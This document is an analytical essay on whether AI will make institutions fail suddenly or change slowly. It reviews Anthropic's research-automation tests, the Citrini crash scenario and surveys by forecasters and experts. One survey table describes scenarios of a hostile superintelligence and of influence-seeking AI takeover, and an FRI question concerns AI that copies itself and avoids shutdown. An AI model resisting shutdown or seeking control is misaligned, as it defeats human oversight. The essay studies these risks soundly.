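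In one of Anthropic's tests, the model must make a small training program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speedup. But the task has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check, and the size of the speedup depends on how much the original code can be improved.

To interpret such results, Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They want to measure what the agent adds beyond the low-hanging fruit. In a made-up example, a person needs 100 hours to pick 100 apples, and a robot can pick the lowest 60 in one hour. The robot looks 60 times as fast as the person during that hour, but the person still needs 40 hours to pick the rest, so the whole harvest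 is only about 2.4 times as fast.

Anthropic has also tested a group of agents on a less clearly defined task, the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

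Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had its models suggest a next step for each. Another copy of Claude rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. Such a model would be useful to a researcher who has gone wrong, but it could not yet run the project, because its suggestions are usually worse when the researcher is choosing well.

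OpenAI's researchers now also rely on AI much more. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from the company in which the median researcher's use of AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, a working year of use would cost roughly $150,000. The chart doesn't measure what the company gets in return for this spending.

These results are strong evidence that AI is speeding up parts of AI research, but they don't show that the whole process has sped up by a similar amount. Narayanan expects AI to keep improving fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run. He accepts that a laboratory could achieve recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor, but denies that this would suddenly put everyone out of work.

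### From faster research to a failed institution

Even after an explosion in AI research, several more steps would have to occur before a court or tax office stopped working. The arguments for the fast view are much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

| Step | Support in the fast view | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most AI research | Argued, with growing evidence | People still choose the problems |
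| Research as a whole speeds up | Argued from models and company data | Chips, checking and judgement may set the pace |
| Far more capable systems follow | Argued, partly by extending past trends | Each improvement may be harder to find |
| These systems quickly affect work, markets or security | Mostly assumed for work, better argued for cyberattacks | Organisations adopt new tools slowly |
| Institutions can't respond in time | Mostly assumed, though slow lawmaking supports it | Regulators with existing powers can act within weeks |
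| An institution loses its function and has no replacement | Assumed | Institutions can work badly for years without stopping |

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step in such a sequence does not automatically support the rest. If each of these six steps had an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 26 percent chance. The total risk of failure would be higher, since an institution can also fail in other ways.

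They also describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. They point out that a growing gap doesn't prove failure, because safeguards may have enough margin to cope. Conversely, a gap that has stayed the same for years may already be dangerous. Charting AI's progress against new laws therefore can't show when an institution will break.

Anthropic, whose figures provide much of the evidence for the early steps, expects the later ones to take time. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. When its engineers began producing more code, human review became the bottleneck. It adds that more intelligence can't make an election happen sooner than the constitution allows or reveal early what a drug does over decades of use.

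Both camps therefore expect many institutions to change slowly, but they disagree about whether this protects them. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, because AI can do little to an office that hasn't adopted it. People in the fast camp think slow change leaves institutions exposed, because they will be unprepared when the pressure comes. Which camp is right about a given institution depends on whether AI can harm that institution even if it doesn't adopt AI.

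### A financial crash in 2028

Financial markets are one place where slow adoption might not help. On 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction, in the preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the loop at the centre of the essay's scenario. Companies replace software engineers, financial advisers and managers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. People without salaries buy less, which puts companies under pressure to cut costs again. By June 2028 in this scenario, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen by 38 percent.

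Debt turns this decline into a crisis. Well-paid borrowers, whom lenders had considered safe, stop paying their mortgages, which are part of a $13 trillion total. Software companies owned by private investment funds default on billions in loans because customers now use AI to build their own software.

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal within days. He noted that job advertisements for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier and that surveys found little growth in the daily use of AI at work. He also argued that replacing office workers on this scale would require vastly more computing power, and that the extra demand would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks, which would slow the loop.

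His main objection is that if AI lowers a company's costs, either its customers pay less or its owners earn more. Customers can spend what they save, and owners can spend or invest their profits or pay tax on them. Total demand would collapse as Citrini describes only if wages collapsed and the owners left their gains unspent.

This objection is strong against the claim that nothing would stop the loop of layoffs. As in other cascades, the layoffs would grow without limit only if each round were at least as large as the one before, and spending by customers and owners makes that less likely.

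The objection is weaker for debt. Cheaper groceries do little to help a laid-off manager whose mortgage payment stays the same, and her lender can't wait ten years for new industries to hire her. An economy could gain from AI overall while the losses fell on a few banks that had lent to workers it later displaced.

Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, compared the scenario to the Engels' pause, when British output grew much faster than wages. But that pause lasted decades, so it is a better precedent for long stagnation than for a crash within two years.

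Citrini's numbers also have a precedent. In 2009, American unemployment reached 10 percent after share prices had fallen by more than half. Many banks failed and the government rescued others, but the courts and benefit offices kept working. A crisis of that size would become a catastrophic failure of institutions only if a rescue failed too. A rescue could fail if the government no longer collected income tax from the people it had to support.

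Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's fall in share prices may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Share prices fall for many reasons, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the essay. Investors' reaction to it is still a small example of Jedlička's point that people may respond to what they expect from AI before the technology arrives.

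### Harm that does not wait for adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) rely on slow diffusion in their argument about jobs but not in their argument about misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. They drew this distinction in a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but not their view of safety. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

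If the prime minister was right that the November 2026 attack on the DWP was AI-based, the department's careful approach to its own AI models did not protect it.

Defenders can use AI too, but they may not be able to act on what it finds. In the first weeks of an Anthropic project to find flaws in important software, one of the company's models found more than 10,000 serious ones. The hard part was repairing them fast enough. A hospital may need to test each repair before installing it, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the hospital hasn't repaired.

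Institutions can fail suddenly even when the average rate of AI adoption is slow. If only one in 20 of a country's public bodies handed its main work to AI over ten years, adoption would be slow. But if one of those bodies paid everyone's pension, a single fault could leave millions without money.

### Buying time

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, distinguishes three possible futures by how much preparation would help. It argues that planning would be useless if change swept everything away, and that familiar policies would be enough if the change were like that brought by personal computers. It sees preparation as most important between these extremes, when the basic structure of work and government changes within one lifetime.

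Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks governments move too slowly to keep up with AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter, reports that about 1,337 employees of the main Western AI companies have signed a statement with a similar aim. The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

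No tools yet exist for verifying a pause in AI development. According to Anthropic, a useful pause would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Companies can hide model training far more easily than states can hide missile silos, and a company that secretly continued might take the lead. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, but this commits it to little until verification is possible.

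A pause in development would not stop people from adopting existing AI models, but institutions would at least be adapting to a technology that had stopped changing. In mathematical models of rate-induced tipping, stopping the change early enough can save a system that would otherwise fail. A pause would help some institutions more than others. Six months is plenty for a regulator that already has the necessary powers, since American regulators introduced new circuit breakers five weeks after the Flash Crash. A law like the AI Act takes far longer, with its first high-risk duties applying more than six years after it was proposed.

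Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen institutions than restrict what companies can release. They argue that restrictions target harms that may never happen and burden companies for what criminals might do. Governments may also impose them by emergency order, without the usual democratic checks. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent ingredient, and they think rival states can match the best models within months. They favour resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that protection doesn't depend on any single one.

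Kapoor and Narayanan partly acknowledge a weakness in their proposal. Resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, and they describe the American federal government as sclerotic. If governments are too slow to regulate AI, they may also be too slow to strengthen hospitals and benefits offices against it. A short delay in releasing models could help, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. But a benefits office that gets two months' warning of a model able to break into its systems can act on it only if it still employs people who know how to repair those systems.

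## How forecasters weigh slow change against sudden failure

The value of a delay in AI development depends on how fast AI would otherwise advance and how likely institutions are to fail at that speed. Researchers have asked thousands of people about the speed of AI progress and the risk of disaster. Experts who compared fast progress with slower progress thought fast progress was much more likely to end in catastrophe. But hardly anyone has asked forecasters whether a court or a tax authority would fail suddenly or change slowly, so most existing forecasts bear on that question only indirectly.

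### Which catastrophe researchers expected

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them (56 percent) replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The survey had no question about speed, so the last column here is an interpretation.

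| Scenario | What happens | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Sudden |
| Influence-seeking AI | Many systems learn by accident to seek influence, and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Slow build-up, sudden end |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI pursues what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Gradual |
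| War | Developments in AI make a war between people far worse | Mostly sudden |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Either |

The median estimate was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other scenarios." Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians for the five were close. Each scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one respondent, while 89 percent of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10 percent or less. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

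About 69 percent had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. That could mean they had come to see gradual scenarios as more likely, or that they had heard of more ways for things to go wrong quickly.

The sample came mostly from organisations that already worried about AI, which can greatly affect the estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that in a survey from 2012 to 2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while technical researchers put it at around 7 percent.

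The survey is now mainly of historical interest because the researchers answered it more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. It has no close successor. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still identified a lack of data on which scenarios experts find most plausible.

A study by two research groups at MIT, published in June 2026, partly fills the gap. A panel of 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). They judged that five would stay above 10 percent even with cost-effective precautions. Some of the five, such as cyberattacks, would probably be sudden, while others, such as inequality and the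 centralisation of power, would usually build up over years.

However, "catastrophic" covered anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1 percent of annual world output, and most institutions would survive it.

Another panel was less pessimistic about a similar threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event occurred, the experts saw a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. These figures imply about a 15 percent chance by 2031 from all causes combined, whereas the MIT panel gave more than 10 percent to each of 18 risks by 2030. Part of the difference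 may arise because the word "event" excludes losses that accumulate through thousands of small frauds.

The panel most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Both would be abrupt, but the question was about events, so the panel could hardly have named a gradual cause.

### Two groups who could not persuade each other

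The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, has examined why forecasters disagree about AI. In spring 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Neither group was a random sample. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement.

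In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that after eight weeks of reading, arguing and forecasting, the median concerned participant's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The debate contributed little even to these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

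The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods and for a wider range of bad outcomes, including human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average wellbeing falling below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
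| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30 percent because each is the median of a different set of answers. Many participants acknowledged that forecasts for the year 3023 are close to guesswork. The sceptics still considered AI dangerous, but they mostly thought the danger would come later, which leaves institutions more time to adapt and to decay.

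Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that important tasks would still need people, or that robots would lag behind software. The sceptics also saw a 20 percent chance that people would develop such powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent for the concerned group.

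The sceptics' 0.12 percent includes a collapse short of extinction only if it keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. It would not include the fall of every government in 2060 if people had rebuilt them by 2200. The low figure is therefore not a measure of confidence in institutions. Sceptics tended to give more weight than the concerned group to a major collapse of civilisation followed by recovery.

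Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* attributes some of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Neither historical comparison reveals much about how an institution such as a benefits office would cope with AI.

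### What would change their minds

FRI also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. The best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. If nobody had found this by the end of 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 25 to about 23 percent. If somebody had, the median sceptic would raise theirs from 0.1 to 1 percent.

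For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would on average close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. Most of that would come from concerned people becoming less worried after years without the result they feared. A warning about AI would therefore persuade some people much more than others, even if everyone accepted that it was accurate.

If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the danger, the median estimate among concerned participants would drop from 25 to 6 percent. Most of the sceptics wouldn't change their estimates, because they didn't consider those researchers' opinions good evidence.

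### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

FRI now also runs a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists alongside superforecasters and members of the public, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced. In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. It described two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

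| Median expert's chance of such a catastrophe | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the forecasts, rapid progress makes the catastrophe five times as likely by 2050 or 2100, and more than twelve times as likely by 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists both said that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a very large one. This would work better if the smaller disasters came years apart, which is another reason the speed of progress matters.

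These figures are useful because they compare speeds directly, but they concern mass death. A country could lose its pension system without coming near the threshold. The threshold also excludes the slow loss of influence described in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people may even live longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel associates rapid progress with over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and ten more years of life expectancy.

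The panel's closest question to institutional failure was about democracy. China and Russia are the only two of the world's ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit classes as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. The forecast doesn't distinguish a coup from years of legal erosion, because only a country's status in 2040 counts.

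An earlier result from the panel shows how question wording can mislead people. In response to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected its description of a 23 percent figure for rapid progress. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would judge, in 2030, that the rapid scenario fitted best. That isn't the same as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, since a panelist who was sure progress would be moderate might still expect 23 percent of the panel to call it rapid.

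### Economists expect modest change, with a long tail

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used a similar set of scenarios with a moderate one in the middle. They contacted 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and 147 (3 percent) completed the survey. After checks, 69 economists and 52 AI specialists remained. The survey took about eight hours on average, which helps explain the low response rate and may have made people with strong views more likely to finish.

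On average, the economists gave a 39 percent chance to slow progress, 47 percent to moderate progress and 14 percent to rapid progress by 2030. They expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 percent a year, close to its recent pace. If progress was rapid, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5 percent. In that case, they also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI.

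That averages about 0.3 percentage points a year over 25 years. In the spring of 2020, the same figure fell by more than three points in two months, and American institutions kept working, though with enormous emergency spending. The median forecast looks much more like gradual transformation than sudden failure.

Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual ranges for the rapid scenario and found about a 14 percent chance that labor force participation would be below 45 percent by 2050. In that extreme case, a government that depends on taxes from workers would have to raise much of its money in some other way, possibly within a few years. The forecasts cover only 2030 and 2050, so they don't show whether the economists imagined a steady decline or a sudden drop between those dates.

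The economists also disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Yet the debate between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* has produced many more forecasts about AI's progress than about what happens to an office that uses it.

### What other surveys leave out

The largest survey of AI researchers barely distinguishes between sudden and gradual outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals responded, about 15 percent of those contacted (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Depending on the question's wording, 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

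One survey question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who feared a sudden takeover and one who expected people to lose influence over a century could both answer 10 percent. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who later regretted taking part, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify a mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it was important to know whether researchers were concerned. Both points are reasonable, but finding out what kind of preparation would help requires asking about the mechanism.

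The same problem affects people who think about these risks full-time. Fifty-nine people who planned to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security agreed to make their answers public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, again given as a single figure.

Forecasts of dates can also depend on small differences in wording. The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how people reacted to the wording.

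In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. A finance ministry could plan for 2050 and still not know whether its work would change over 20 years or six months.

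Public forecasting platforms have similar limits. Metaculus, where anyone can make predictions, hosts questions about economic growth and when AI will reach particular levels. One long-running question is whether the world's population will fall by at least 10 percent within five years. Such questions need a clear number to be scored, but a gradual change in what a court does rarely comes with one.

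Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts more directly about society for *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), and 386 replied. About 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and 45 percent thought people would be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient once AI was significantly more advanced. The experts were not a random sample, so these percentages describe only those who replied.

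The experts could also write essays, but the essay question was based on the premise that AI would probably play a much larger role, which it described as a "transformative change", so anyone who expected little to happen would have had trouble answering. Many of the essays in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience* describe slow erosion. Fernando Barrio, who teaches law and business in London, expects AI to make life easier to navigate but harder to contest, especially in countries with weak institutions. Antoine Vergne, who organises public consultations, worries about social instability if people lose their jobs rapidly and have no way to get new ones. The essays offer useful hypotheses but can't show how likely either outcome is.

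### Combining speed with the chance of failure

Forecasts of speed and forecasts of failure are easier to use together. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of fast AI progress and a 70 percent chance of slow progress. An institution has a 20 percent chance of sudden failure if progress is fast and a 3 percent chance if it is slow. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any others:

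0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 3% = 6% + 2.1% = 8.1%

About three quarters of the total risk comes from fast progress, even though slow progress is more than twice as likely. Changing one number at a time shows which disagreements matter most.

| Change to the invented numbers | Total risk | Share from fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 74% |
| Chance of fast progress falls to 10% | 4.7% | 43% |
| Chance of fast progress rises to 60% | 13.2% | 91% |
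| Failure if fast falls to 5% | 3.6% | 42% |
| Failure if fast rises to 40% | 14.1% | 85% |
| Failure if slow rises to 6% | 10.2% | 59% |

Doubling the chance of fast progress raises the overall chance of sudden failure by almost as much as doubling the chance of failure under fast progress. But an institution can influence only the second. A benefits office, for example, can keep staff who know how to pay people by hand.

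If the office were about as likely to fail at either speed, arguments about speed would hardly affect the total. Forecasters disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants how economic growth above 15 percent in a single year would affect the chance of an existential catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four expected no net effect. Some of the eight saw such growth as evidence that humans could control powerful AI.

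The same calculation with real forecasts suggests that moderate progress, which neither camp in the debate discusses much, may account for a large part of the risk. The FRI panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent after slow progress and 10 percent after rapid progress. If we weight these figures by the economists' chances for the three scenarios, slow progress contributes about 0.8 percentage points to the overall risk and rapid progress 1.4. The FRI report gives no figure for moderate progress. If it were 5 percent, moderate progress would contribute 2.4 points, more than half of the total of 4.5. The total is only a rough illustration because it combines answers from two groups.

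Forecasters can add gradual harm in the same way. Suppose the chance that an institution slowly stops serving people is 10 percent if progress is fast and 30 percent if it is slow, because slow progress leaves more time for erosion before anyone reacts. With a 30 percent chance of fast progress, the total chance of erosion is 24 percent. If the chance of fast progress drops to 10 percent, the risk of sudden failure falls from 8.1 to 4.7 percent, but the risk of erosion rises to 28 percent. On these invented numbers, a forecast that combines the two risks into one figure for "AI risk" could stay almost the same even though the best response had changed completely.

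### How experts did before the Soviet collapse

Few Western specialists in the mid-1980s expected the Soviet Union to break up within a decade. Many knew that its economy was in trouble but expected a long decline, so their main mistake was about how the system would fail.

People who lived under communism were surprised too. Kuran's *Now out of Never* cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall opened. Only 5 percent said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution, and another 18 percent said they had expected one, but not so quickly. Even these figures may be too high, since people tend to believe afterwards that they saw an event coming.

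The few who predicted a Soviet collapse often got the cause or the date wrong. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in 1970 whether the country would survive until 1984, but he expected a war with China to break it up. The French historian Emmanuel Todd predicted the Soviet Union's fall in 1976, partly because infant mortality had been rising. Todd's evidence holds up better, though hindsight makes it easy to find one correct prediction among many wrong ones.

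American intelligence agencies did better once the Soviet crisis was visible. In November 1990 they gave roughly even odds that the situation would continue to deteriorate over the next year without reaching anarchy. They gave anarchy, military intervention and a turn for the better about one chance in five or less each. Hardliners attempted a coup nine months later, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The estimate was useful because it described several possible outcomes and gave odds for each, but by then governments had little time to prepare.

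### Tetlock's experts and a better statistical model

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether such failures were typical. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. On average, these experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time.

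Experts who drew on many ideas and changed their minds tended to forecast better than those with one big theory. Tetlock later found that superforecasters could consistently beat other forecasters, but mostly on questions that closed within about a year. Their record is good evidence that they can forecast next year's election, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast how a tax authority will change by 2050.

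Tetlock's simple rules also have a weakness here, because a forecaster who always predicts "no collapse" will be right nearly every year and look highly skilled until a collapse happens. Accuracy over a quiet decade therefore can't show whether the forecaster would recognise a collapse.

Statistical models can at least identify the countries most at risk. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues on the Political Instability Task Force used a country's type of government, its infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and official discrimination against minorities. With these they could distinguish countries about to become unstable from those that stayed stable, two years ahead and with over 80 percent accuracy.

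Even this model produces many false alarms. Serious instability begins in about three of 160 countries in a typical year. If the model flagged the 32 countries most at risk and caught nearly all the new cases, about 29 of the 32 would still be false alarms. A donor could use such a list to decide where to place emergency supplies, but not to predict that a particular government was about to fall.

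None of the four facts measures dependence on software or the speed of technological change, because neither had caused much instability in the decades the researchers studied. A rich democracy would get a low score for civil war, but that score wouldn't help much in predicting whether an AI failure could stop its benefit payments.

### How recent AI forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI would soon be able to do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise finds that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating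 progress.

Some prominent forecasts have predicted change too soon. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and have often struggled to hire enough. AI has also progressed more slowly so far than *AI 2027* predicted.

Hinton was wrong partly about the technology and partly about what hospitals need from a radiologist, who also talks to other doctors and takes responsibility for a diagnosis. Forecasters can expect too little from AI and still expect institutions to change too quickly. Together, these errors suggest giving rapid AI progress more weight than the economists did, while being careful about inferring from a more capable model that an institution will change or fail.

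Forecasters have almost no record on that step. Nobody has scored a large set of predictions about AI and institutional failure, partly because few people have made predictions precise enough to score. A forecast from FRI's panel shows how specific they have to be. The panel gave a 50 percent chance that the American, British or European Union authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because both models had already been released.

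A forecasting platform could ask whether any of 30 named countries will leave at least a million people without a scheduled benefit payment for two weeks by the end of 2028. It could ask separately about failures caused by software faults, cyberattacks and staff shortages, and request one forecast that assumes slow AI progress and another that assumes rapid progress. To cover gradual change, it could ask what share of refused claims a person will have read in full. Most countries would probably report no missed payments, so the platform would also need questions about shorter outages to identify accurate forecasters before a serious failure.
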